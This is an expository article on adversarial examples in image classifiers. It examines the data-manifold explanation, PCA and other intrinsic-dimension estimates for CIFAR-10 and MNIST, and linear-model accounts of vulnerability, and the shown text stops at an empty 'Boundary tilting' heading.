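# Linear approximations of the data manifold and the adversarial vulnerability of deep classifiers

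## Adversarial examples, data manifolds and principal components

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, though people see no relevant change. Researchers have argued since 2013 about why deep neural networks are vulnerable to such changes. One family of explanations is geometric. In this view, natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. A network learns to label this surface, and an adversarial change pushes an image off it into a region where the training data gave the network no information.

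Checking this idea requires a description of the surface. The simplest is a flat one from principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method dating from 1901. Curved descriptions come from fitting many small flat pieces or from training a neural network to model the surface.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and treated the attack as an optimisation problem. An image is a vector x of n pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ with the smallest L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), for which x + δ is still a legal image and the network gives it a chosen wrong label. This problem cannot in practice be solved exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss on the wrong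 label, and searched for the smallest weight on size that still produced the error. In one set of images, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 steps in pixel value in an ordinary digital image.

A second way to measure δ is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it for a much cheaper attack, which they motivated by arguing that networks behave almost linearly. The attacker computes the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

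δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the best-known adversarial example, which starts from a photograph of a panda. After a perturbation of size ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, the network GoogLeNet labels the photograph "gibbon", though it looks the same as the original.

The same perturbation can be small in the L∞ norm and much larger in the L2 norm. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n = 3,072. The usual limit for attacks on it is an L∞ norm of 8/255, about 0.03. A perturbation that changes every coordinate by this maximum has an L2 norm of 0.03 × √3,072, or roughly 1.7.

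For a given norm and limit, a classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the limit produces an error. Researchers cannot check every perturbation, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that are still classified correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives an upper bound, since a better attack may be found. One standard network in their experiments classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

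Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with n = 784. For one small network, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.063 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but about half were still classified correctly. The L2 norm was about 1.8 for the adversarial perturbations and about 28 for the noise. The direction of a perturbation evidently matters much more than its size, and the manifold account is a proposal about which directions are dangerous.

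### The data manifold

The manifold hypothesis holds that high-dimensional data of practical interest lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) surveys the arguments for it. Filling in pixel values at random would practically never produce a natural image, so natural images are sparse in the space. They are also smoothly connected, since one can always deform a natural image a little and still have a natural image. Moreover, the number of samples needed to estimate an arbitrary distribution by standard methods grows exponentially with the dimension, yet generative models learn to produce convincing images. This would be much less surprising if the number of samples needed depended on the dimension of the surface rather than the number of pixels.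 Direct estimates of that dimension on image datasets are orders of magnitude below the number of pixels.

The ambient dimension n is the number of input coordinates. The intrinsic dimension k is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the manifold, and the codimension n − k is the number of independent directions that lead off it. A sheet of paper curled up in a room has intrinsic dimension 2 and codimension 1. If the photographs in CIFAR-10 had an intrinsic dimension of, say, 30, their codimension would be 3,072 − 30 = 3,042.

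To make "along" and "off" precise, suppose that a smooth function g maps k coordinates τ to points of the manifold. Zhang and Zha, in *Principal Manifolds and Nonlinear Dimension Reduction via Local Tangent Space Alignment*, set the problem up in this way. The derivatives of g with respect to its k coordinates are k vectors in the ambient space, and they span the tangent space at that point, which is the flat k-dimensional space that best fits the manifold there. Directions perpendicular to it are normal directions. Any perturbation then splits into a tangent part and a normal part, and by Pythagoras their squared L2 lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. (The L∞ norm has no such property, one reason why the geometric literature leans on L2.)

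For a curved manifold, the split is accurate only to first order. The gap between the manifold and its tangent space grows with the square of the step size. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a tangent step of 0.1 ends about 0.005 outside the circle. This gap hardly matters for perturbations that are small compared with the radius of curvature, but whether adversarial perturbations are that small is an empirical question about the data.

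In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) model each class as its own manifold, surrounded by a tube containing every point within distance ε of it. A classifier is robust to all perturbations of size up to ε exactly when it labels the whole tube correctly. The manifold has k dimensions, but the tube has all n dimensions of the input space, so a classifier can be correct everywhere on the manifold and still be wrong in much of the tube. As the codimension n − k increases, an adversary has more directions away from the manifold in which to search for an error.

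### Principal component analysis

PCA replaces the unknown surface with a flat one. Take N data points x₁, …, x_N and subtract their mean x̄ from each. The covariance matrix is

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

an n × n table of how each pair of pixels varies together. The variance of the data along a unit vector a is aᵀCa. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show how to find the direction in which this variance is largest: maximising aᵀCa under the constraint aᵀa = 1 leads to the equation

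Ca = λa

so the best direction is an eigenvector of C, and the variance along it is the eigenvalue λ. Looking for the next-best direction perpendicular to it gives another eigenvector, and so on. These eigenvectors, ranked by eigenvalue from λ₁ down to λₙ, are the principal components.

Keeping the top k of them as the columns of a matrix U gives a flat k-dimensional approximation to the data. The point on it nearest to x is

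x̂ = x̄ + UUᵀ(x − x̄)

Two numbers measure how good the fit is. The explained variance is the fraction (λ₁ + … + λₖ)/(λ₁ + … + λₙ) of the total variance, and the mean squared reconstruction error, the average of ‖x − x̂‖², is the sum of the eigenvalues left out. No other flat k-dimensional surface has a smaller error. Jolliffe and Cadima give the example of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each. The first two components explain 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot keeps over 95% of it. The first component roughly corresponds to the size of the tooth and the second to an aspect of its shape.

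PCA ranks components by eigenvalue but does not determine the number to keep, k. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the variance as a common cut-off and call it subjective. The choice of k affects whether an adversarial perturbation counts as on-manifold. For example, a perturbation along the 100th component is off-manifold if k = 50 and on-manifold if k = 200.

The directions in which images vary most may not be the ones that best predict their labels. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) lists as one of PCA's assumptions that large variances mark important structure, and describes this assumption as strong and sometimes incorrect. For example, overall brightness varies a lot between photographs but has little to do with whether they show a cat or a dog, and the details that distinguish the two may contribute very little variance. A subspace can therefore reconstruct images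 well but omit information that a classifier legitimately uses.

### Curved alternatives

Local PCA fits a separate flat approximation at each data point. It computes the covariance matrix of the point's nearest neighbours and takes the span of the top k eigenvectors as the tangent space there. It remains the most common method for estimating tangent spaces, according to *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025). The neighbourhood is difficult to choose. It must contain at least k + 1 points, because fewer cannot span k directions once their mean is subtracted, but it must also be small enough that the manifold barely bends inside it. In *Tangent space estimation for smooth embeddings of Riemannian manifolds*, Tyagi, Vural and Frossard (2012) derived conditions on the neighbourhood's width and the sampling density that keep the angle between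 the estimated and true tangent spaces small with high probability. Shrinking the neighbourhood reduces the effect of curvature, but *Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) reports that local PCA with few neighbours, though accurate on clean data, is extremely sensitive to noise.

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image x to a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder reconstructs x approximately from the code. Training minimises the average squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. If both networks were linear, the best reconstructions would come from reproducing the PCA subspace, so an autoencoder is in effect a nonlinear version of PCA. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain why the set of decoder outputs need not be the data manifold, even if the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. The encoder may leave parts of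 the latent space unused, and the decoder can map codes from those parts to any image. The set of images that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly need not be the manifold either, since it may include points off the manifold.

Generative models turn random latent codes into new images. When the code has fewer dimensions than the image, the outputs form a learned manifold, and the derivatives of the generator give the manifold's tangent space at each output. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues find that diffusion models and some generative adversarial networks can capture a distribution on a low-dimensional manifold, while models that maximise the likelihood of the data, such as variational autoencoders and normalizing flows, have difficulty doing so. Those models assign a density to the full n-dimensional space, in which a low-dimensional manifold has zero volume. The usual measure of mismatch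 between model and data is then infinite, and maximising likelihood no longer amounts to reducing it. Such a model may still generate good images, but it locates the manifold less reliably.

### A circle in the plane

The smallest case in which PCA fails has two coordinates. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* uses the position of a person on a Ferris wheel. Let the points be (cos θ, sin θ), with the angle θ spread evenly over the circle. One number describes each point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The mean is the centre of the wheel, and since cos²θ and sin²θ both average ½ while cos θ · sin θ averages zero, the covariance matrix is

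C = ( ½ 0 ; 0 ½ )

Both eigenvalues are ½, so every direction in the plane is an equally good top component and explains half of the variance.

If we keep only the horizontal axis, the points at θ and −θ project to the same spot, so the top and bottom halves of the wheel become indistinguishable. The horizontal axis is tangent to the wheel at the top but normal to it at the rightmost point, where PCA therefore classifies on-manifold steps as off-manifold and vice versa. Keeping both components reduces the reconstruction error to zero, but it treats the entire plane as the manifold. The centre of the wheel then counts as on-manifold even though no data point is near it, and there is no off-manifold direction left in which to look for adversarial examples.

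Local PCA works well here. For neighbours within an angle α (in radians) on either side of a point, the variance is about α²/3 along the tangent and α⁴/45 along the normal. At α = 0.1, the tangent variance is 1,500 times the normal variance. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate adds 0.01 to both variances. The tangent variance is then only about a third larger than the normal variance, and PCA on a handful of neighbours can easily pick the wrong direction.

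An autoencoder whose code is a single number can follow nearly the whole circle, with an average error far below that of one-component PCA. It cannot reconstruct every point correctly, because any continuous map from a circle to a line sends some distinct points to the same value. The autoencoder has to cut the circle somewhere, and on a short arc around the cut the code sweeps from one end of its range to the other and the reconstructions are wrong. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show more generally that a k-dimensional sphere cannot be embedded in a k-dimensional latent space, and note that 2k + 1 latent dimensions are always enough for a k-dimensional manifold. Two are enough for the circle, but a decoder with a two-dimensional code can produce points away from the circle, so the problem of unused codes returns.

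PCA is less flexible than a learned manifold model but more predictable. Its subspace depends only on the data and k, apart from ties between eigenvalues like the one above, and can be computed with standard linear algebra. Converting k coefficients into an image and back returns exactly the same coefficients, and distances between coefficient vectors equal distances between the corresponding images. A learned model can follow the manifold's curvature, but two training runs may give different manifolds, reconstructions are inexact, and a small change in the latent code may produce a large change in pixels. When an experiment with a learned manifold finds an "on-manifold" adversarial example, the manifold model's own error is therefore always a possible explanation.

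### How much falls in a subspace by chance

Any measurement of how far a perturbation leaves the manifold needs a comparison with chance. Let δ be random noise whose n coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance σ². Rotate the axes so that the first k of them span the subspace of interest. Rotation leaves noise of this kind uncorrelated with variance σ² along every axis, so the expected squared length of δ is nσ² in total and kσ² inside the subspace. The expected share is

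kσ² / nσ² = k/n

This random-direction baseline holds both for normally distributed noise and for noise that moves each pixel up or down by ε at random. It holds for any fixed subspace, including one found by PCA or the tangent space of a learned manifold.

The square root of the share is a ratio of lengths, so the part of δ inside the subspace is about √(k/n) times as long as δ. A random perturbation therefore has to be √(n/k) times longer than one confined to the subspace to have the same effect there. For k = 30 and n = 3,072, the share is just under 1%, and the random perturbation has to be about 10 times longer. The share varies little between draws in so many dimensions, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point.

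With k = 1, the same formula explains much of what happened to the MNIST digits. Noise of length 28 in 784 dimensions has a component of only about 28/√784 = 1 along any one direction, while the adversarial perturbation, of length 1.8, lay entirely along a direction the attacker chose.

Pure noise would have about 99% of its squared length off a 30-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10, so finding the same share for adversarial perturbations would not support the manifold account. If their share were 95%, the perturbations would still be mostly off the subspace, but they would have five times as much of their squared length on it as chance predicts.

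### Four claims

The statement that adversarial examples are images pushed off a flat data manifold bundles together four claims:

1. Data lie on or near a set of low intrinsic dimension.
2. A flat subspace of low dimension describes that set well.
3. Adversarial perturbations leave the set, and do so more than random ones would.
4. Leaving the set is the reason why the classifier errs.

A manifold can have a low intrinsic dimension without being nearly flat. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, but no straight line approximates it well. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's account requires that perturbations leave the manifold and that this causes the errors, but it uses curved manifolds, so evidence against flatness would not undermine it. Work that uses principal components to represent the manifold also requires the manifold to be nearly flat.

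The hardest step to test is the one from observing that perturbations leave the data manifold to concluding that the classifier errs because they leave it. A toy example in the plane shows why. All the data lie on the horizontal axis, with one class to the right of zero and the other to the left. A classifier that labels points by the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ makes no mistakes on these data, because x₂ is always zero. Yet moving the point (1, 0) down by slightly more than 0.1 changes its label. About 99% of the squared length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label is off the axis, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the manifold account fits this example.

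A second classifier uses the sign of x₁ − 0.9. It misclassifies every point with x₁ between 0 and 0.9, but its test accuracy will still be high if data seldom fall there. Moving (1, 0) left by slightly more than 0.1 also changes its predicted label, without leaving the axis. An attacker could add vertical movement, which would make the perturbation partly off-manifold but contribute nothing to the error. To tell the two classifiers apart, one has to delete the vertical part of each perturbation and classify the point again. This restores the right answer for the classifier that relied on x₂, but not for the one with the misplaced threshold.

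## How many dimensions image data need

Two of the four claims concern only the data: images lie near a set of low intrinsic dimension, and a flat subspace of low dimension describes that set well. One can check both by counting the dimensions of the same datasets in several ways, without attacking a classifier. Published counts range from 7 to 216 for CIFAR-10 and from 7 to 706 for MNIST, partly because of estimation error and partly because the methods count different things.

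### Counting with a flat subspace

The simplest way to count the dimensions is to find how many principal components together explain a chosen share of the variance. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) did this for CIFAR-10 and MNIST in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. For CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 components explain 90% of the variance and 216 explain 95%. For MNIST, 86 of the 784 components explain 90% and 153 explain 95%. Melamed and colleagues take the small fraction of components needed as support for modelling image data as a flat subspace.

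The remaining variance is spread over many components, though. On CIFAR-10, raising the cut-off from 90% to 95% of the variance adds 118 components, which more than doubles the count.

The participation ratio needs no cut-off. It uses all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

The ratio equals n if the variance is the same in every direction and 1 if all of it lies along a single direction. Salvatore and colleagues report a ratio of about 10 for single classes of CIFAR-10 (10 for cats, 11 for trucks) and about 20 for single classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers per image.

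Data with a participation ratio of 10 may need many more than 10 components. Suppose one component has half of the variance and 100 others have 0.5% each. The participation ratio is then 1/(0.5² + 100 × 0.005²), or about 4, but it takes 81 components to explain 90% of the variance. Because the ratio squares the eigenvalues, the many small ones have little effect on it. The figures of 10 and 98 for CIFAR-10 are therefore compatible, even before allowing for the difference between a single class and the whole dataset.

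### Counting from the distances between neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods try to measure the intrinsic dimension k directly, whether or not the manifold is flat. If points lie evenly on a k-dimensional surface, the number within a distance r of a given point grows like rᵏ. When k is large, this growth is so steep that a point's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it. The methods therefore estimate k from the ratios of these distances.

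The two-nearest-neighbour method uses only the ratio μ of the second-nearest distance to the nearest. In theory, the share of points with a ratio below μ is 1 − μ⁻ᵏ, and one picks the k that best fits the observed ratios. The median ratio is 2 to the power 1/k, which is 1.41 for k = 2, 1.035 for k = 20 and 1.007 for k = 100. A maximum-likelihood version, which Levina and Bickel published in 2004, uses the distances T₁, …, Tₘ from a point x to its m nearest neighbours:

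k̂(x) = [ (1/(m − 1)) · Σⱼ log(Tₘ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to m − 1

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied the maximum-likelihood version to standard datasets, averaging the inverses of the estimates over all images. As m rose from 3 to 20, their estimate rose from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, from 7 to 13 for MNIST, and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet. With the two-nearest-neighbour method, Salvatore and colleagues found about 20 dimensions for single CIFAR-10 classes (21 for cats, 23 for trucks).

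The methods behind these numbers do badly on data whose dimension is known, so the numbers are weaker support for a low intrinsic dimension than they appear. Pope and colleagues generated pictures of dogs with a model that has 128 latent numbers, varying some and fixing the rest at zero. With m = 20, the estimated dimension was 19 when 16 numbers varied, 28 when 32 did, 32 when 64 did and 31 when all 128 did. The count of varying numbers is only an upper limit on the dimension, so the last two estimates may be right. Still, an estimate near 30 could evidently come from data with anywhere between 30 and 128 dimensions, and the ImageNet estimates fall in this range.

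A second experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence that the method underestimates dimension. Pope and colleagues added 256-dimensional random noise to CIFAR-10, which raises the true dimension to at least 256. The estimate for m = 5 rose only from 21 to 28. With 2,560 dimensions of noise, it reached 197.

Dimension estimates come out too low mainly because there are too few images. If N points fill a k-dimensional ball of radius R evenly, the nearest point to the centre is at a distance of about R · N^(−1/k). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is 58% of the radius if k = 20 and 90% if k = 100. Points near the edge have neighbours on one side only, so the number of neighbours within a distance r grows more slowly than rᵏ, which lowers the estimate. Salvatore and colleagues note that an accurate estimate needs a sample size exponential in the dimension. They treat their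 two-nearest-neighbour figures as lower bounds in general, though they consider their samples of natural images large enough for accurate estimates.

Other neighbour-based methods disagree with these figures and with each other. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues obtained 96 from a method that corrects for curvature and uneven density, 11 from the two-nearest-neighbour method and 7 from distances along a graph of neighbours. They considered all three methods unreliable for images. The estimate of 11 for the whole dataset also conflicts with the later per-class figure of about 20, because a dataset cannot have a lower dimension than one of its classes.

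### Counting with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in small steps. It uses a network that learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images and points towards more probable images. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) proved that when the noise is weak, the score close to the manifold points almost straight at the nearest point on it, and so is nearly normal to the manifold. Their method takes an image, makes 4n slightly noisy copies of it, where n is the dimension of the image space, and stacks the scores at these copies in a matrix. If the manifold has dimension k, about n − k singular values are large, because the scores span the normal directions, and the other k are close to zero, so counting the small ones gives k.

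On test images built with 100 degrees of freedom, this method gave estimates of 98 and 100, while nearest-neighbour methods gave 34 to 40. On MNIST, Stanczuk and colleagues estimated 152 dimensions, compared with 13 or 14 from nearest neighbours. They concluded that Pope and colleagues' figures need careful interpretation, and *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) repeats the judgement that the nearest-neighbour method severely underestimates the dimension.

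Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, derived a different estimate from the same kind of model. Add noise of standard deviation σ to the data and consider the density at a point x on the manifold. The noise spreads the data out in n − k normal directions, thinning the density by a factor proportional to σ in each, so for small σ

log density at x ≈ (k − n) · log σ + constant

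The slope gives k. For MNIST they found about 130, reasonably close to 152, and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, about 170. CIFAR-10 needs a more elaborate network, and with that network their automatic choice of noise level no longer gave sensible counts. The estimates could still rank images by complexity, but they depended strongly on the architecture. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) uses the training loss itself and proves that this loss cannot fall below the intrinsic dimension. Intuitively, noise along the manifold turns an image into another plausible image, so no network can detect that noise and remove it.

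Kamkari and colleagues also show that the estimated dimension depends on the noise scale σ. For the surface of a thin doughnut, the method returns 2 at low noise, but when σ is larger than the thickness of the ring, it returns 1, as for a circle. The method does not count directions in which the data vary by much less than σ. The dimension of image data may therefore not be useful unless a scale is given.

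### Why the counts disagree

| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, 90% of variance (Melamed and colleagues) | 98 | 86 |
| PCA, 95% of variance (Melamed and colleagues) | 216 | 153 |
| Participation ratio, single classes (Salvatore and colleagues) | about 10 | – |
| Two nearest neighbours, single classes (Salvatore and colleagues) | about 20 | – |
| Nearest neighbours, maximum likelihood (Pope and colleagues) | 13–26 | 7–13 |
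| Local PCA (Stanczuk and colleagues) | – | 38 |
| Probabilistic PCA (Stanczuk and colleagues) | – | 706 |
| Diffusion model, singular values (Stanczuk and colleagues) | – | 152 |
| Diffusion model, density slope (Kamkari and colleagues) | – | about 130 |

Curvature makes linear estimates of dimension too high. Stanczuk and colleagues give an extreme example, the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t), which extends the circle example to 100 dimensions. The curve is one-dimensional, since a single number t locates any point on it. But if t is spread evenly over a full period, every coordinate has variance ½ and no two coordinates are correlated, so all 100 eigenvalues are equal and PCA needs 90 components to capture 90% of the variance. Probabilistic PCA, a version of PCA that chooses the number of components by a statistical criterion, returned 98 for this curve. The diffusion model returned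 1, as did nearest neighbours, which work well when the dimension is this low. Probabilistic PCA also overestimated the dimension of images of blurred blobs, returning 136 for images with 10 degrees of freedom. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) notes that the linear dimension can, in principle, be as large as the ambient dimension.

Uneven variance has the opposite effect and can make an explained-variance count lower than the intrinsic dimension. In a perfectly flat 200-dimensional cloud where 20 directions have variance 1 and the other 180 have variance 0.01, the top 20 components explain 92% of the variance, so the 90% rule gives 20 instead of 200. The count can therefore be above or below the intrinsic dimension. On MNIST it seems to be below, since PCA reaches 90% of the variance with 86 components, while the two diffusion estimates of the intrinsic dimension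 are 130 and 152. The PCA count is thus not evidence that the digits have only 86 degrees of freedom, and it gives no information about how curved their manifold is.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) add to the doubts about the estimators in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They show that nearest-neighbour methods underestimate the dimension, and that the error grows drastically as the true dimension increases. They also prove that passing data through the layers of a standard network cannot raise its intrinsic dimension, because each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Yet in practice the estimates usually rise over the early layers, so even comparisons between them are suspect. Schulte and Rügamer describe the manifold hypothesis itself as still debated.

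The indirect evidence for a low intrinsic dimension has held up better. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) calls direct estimation on natural images difficult and uses synthetic images of known dimension instead. Diffusion models trained on 1,000 to 10,000 of these images produced consistently better samples when the data had 10 dimensions than when they had 100. Pope and colleagues had found a similar pattern in classifiers, which needed more training images when the data had more latent dimensions but almost no more when the images were enlarged. Both results strengthen the earlier argument, based on sample sizes, that the intrinsic dimension is low. Even the highest diffusion estimate for MNIST is about a fifth of n, which supports the loose claim that k is well below n but doesn't settle whether k is 20 or 200.

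### A union of manifolds

All of these methods can return a single number for a dataset, but different kinds of image may have different dimensions. A handwritten 1 varies mainly in position, slant and thickness, while an 8 has two loops that can vary separately. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) proposed that images lie on several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one per class.

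Brown and colleagues tested whether the classes are disconnected by using a limitation of common generative models. A continuous function maps a connected latent space to a connected set of outputs, so one such model cannot cover two separate manifolds without also producing images in between. If the classes are separate, a set of small models, one per class, should do better than a single model with the same computing budget. They measured this with the FID score, a statistical distance between generated and real images. On CIFAR-10, the score improved from 146.7 for a single model to 133.3 for one model per class. Splitting the images at random gave 154.7, so the extra parameters did not cause the improvement. The pattern was the same on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the random split did at least as well as the split by class. On CIFAR-100, which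 has 100 classes, the split by class did much worse than the single model, which they attribute to the small number of images per class.

They then ran the maximum-likelihood neighbour method on each class separately and found a wide range of dimensions within every dataset except SVHN. Estimates from random subsamples of one class varied much less than estimates from different classes, so sampling noise does not explain the range. Bias might explain it, since this is one of the estimators whose comparisons Schulte and Rügamer distrust. The diffusion estimates are better evidence that dimension differs between classes. Stanczuk and colleagues found 66 dimensions for the digit 1, 100 for 7, 113 for 0 and 152 for 9. Classes correspond only approximately to manifolds, since Brown and colleagues allow that 1s and 7s may be connected and that the dimension may vary within a connected piece.

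One flat subspace cannot represent such a union. It has the same dimension everywhere, so a k that suits the 9s is more than twice what the 1s need, and many directions that lead off the manifold of 1s count as on-manifold. It also includes the gaps between the pieces, because the average of any two points in a flat subspace is in the subspace too. If a photograph of a cat and one of a truck both count as on-manifold, so does an equal blend of them. The subspace may also have to be large. Ten flat pieces of 20 dimensions each, pointing in unrelated directions, would need a joint subspace of up to 209 dimensions, with 200 for the pieces and nine for the offsets between their centres.

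### The error of a flat fit at the scale of an attack

Keeping 95% of the variance may be plenty for compressing images. But the manifold account of adversarial examples is about very small displacements, and the part of the data that PCA leaves out is large compared with them.

If the pixels of CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.25, close to the values routinely used to normalise the dataset, then the average squared length of an image after subtracting the mean image is 3,072 × 0.25² = 192. A typical image therefore has length √192, or about 14. A subspace that explains 95% of the variance leaves out 5% of 192, or 9.6, so the typical distance from an image to the subspace is √9.6, or about 3.1. For a subspace of 98 components that explains 90% of the variance, the typical distance is about 4.4. Both distances are more than six times 0.5, a common limit for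 L2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

Distance from the 216-dimensional subspace can hardly separate natural images from adversarial ones, because an unaltered photograph is already about six times as far from the subspace as an attacker is allowed to move it. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5 in a direction perpendicular to both the subspace and the image's existing offset, the distance grows from 3.10 to √(9.6 + 0.25) = 3.14, or just over 1%. If the perturbation points back along the existing offset, the distance falls to 2.6, and the adversarial image is closer to the "manifold" than the original was.

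These figures assume that Melamed and colleagues subtracted the mean image before their PCA, as is standard, but they describe their totals only as sums of squared singular values. If they did not subtract it, the percentages would refer to a larger total that includes the brightness of the average image. The mean pixel value is about 0.47, so the 5% left out would then correspond to a distance of 6.6, and the mismatch would be worse.

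To bring the typical error down to 0.5, a subspace would have to explain 99.87% of the variance. For an error of 0.05, a tenth of the attack's size, it would have to explain about 99.999%. The L∞ limit of 8/255 allows a larger L2 norm, up to about 1.7, but reducing the error to that level still requires 98.5%. Adding components also weakens the test. A random perturbation has 3.2% of its squared length inside a subspace of 98 dimensions and 7.0% inside one of 216, and this share keeps rising as more components leave fewer off-manifold directions.

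The total error is too strict a standard in one respect, because it adds up thousands of small contributions. Beyond the first 216 components, 2,856 directions share a variance of 9.6, so the average standard deviation along one of them is 0.058. A perturbation of 0.5 along such a direction is nearly nine standard deviations, far outside the natural range, even though it barely changes the overall distance from the subspace. Components 99 to 216 also share a variance of 9.6, but there are only 118 of them, so their average standard deviation is 0.29. A perturbation of 0.5 along one of these is less than two standard deviations, which is well within the ordinary variation between photographs, yet an analysis with k = 98 would classify it as entirely off-manifold.

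A flat subspace therefore describes the data well enough for this purpose if natural images vary much less along the attack direction than the attack moves them. Establishing this requires comparing the perturbation with the variance of the data component by component, because the percentage of variance explained is not enough.

Curved descriptions have the same requirement. In the evenly filled ball of 20 dimensions, with a radius of about 14, the nearest of 50,000 images is about 8 away from the centre, or 16 times the L2 limit. Tangent spaces and dimension estimates that rely on neighbours at such distances describe the data at a much coarser scale than that of an attack. Diffusion models can describe it at a finer scale. The lowest noise level in the MNIST model of Stanczuk and colleagues was 0.009 per pixel, a total length of about 0.25. At that scale they counted 152 dimensions, whereas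 an estimate based on neighbours had given 13.

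## Classifiers trained on data in a flat subspace

Suppose that a dataset lies exactly in a flat subspace of k dimensions. The two claims about the data, low intrinsic dimension and flatness, are then true by assumption. The data have no variance outside the subspace, so any step out of it, however small, leaves their natural range. The off-manifold account should work here if it works anywhere. For simple classifiers, one can derive from the training procedure how strongly the classifier responds to such a step.

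### Many small changes in a linear model

The first influential explanation of adversarial examples made no use of a manifold. Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear classifier, which computes a score w · x plus a constant and picks the label by the sign of the score. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most damaging choice is δ = ε · sign(w), which shifts the score by

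w · δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · n · w̄

where w̄ is the average absolute weight. The change to each pixel stays at ε however large the image is, but the effect on the score adds up over all n pixels. If the weights are all of similar size, moving each pixel up or down by ε at random shifts the score by only about ε · √n · w̄, or √n times less. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error of a logistic regression model that tells 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

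Here "linear" describes the classifier, whereas in PCA it describes the data, and neither kind of linearity implies the other. A horizontal line separates the top half of the Ferris wheel from the bottom half, although the wheel is curved, and a highly non-linear network can be trained on data from a flat subspace. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they consist of nearly linear parts. As evidence, they reported that the same one-step attack made a deep network mislabel 89.4% of MNIST digits. This shows that the network's gradient remains a useful guide over a step of that size, but it doesn't establish that the number of pixels makes the network vulnerable.

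In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the score of the unaltered image also grows with n. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies n by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. The L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool it on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the side of the image. The perturbation per pixel stayed at 0.16, so the larger images were no easier to attack. This happened because enlarging a digit adds near-copies of existing pixels, which make the score of the unaltered image grow as fast as the change caused by the perturbation. Pixels that carried no information about the digit would not have this effect.

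Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images have 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images per class, the classifier, an SVM, ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. The smallest change that moves an image to the decision boundary turns its right half grey, and people would also place that grey image halfway between the classes. Neither linearity nor 10,000 dimensions is therefore enough to produce adversarial examples.

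Their last objection was that the perturbations that fool linear models on MNIST are plainly visible and look like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on photographs look like faint noise. An explanation that works for linear models may therefore not apply to deep networks.

### Boundary tilting

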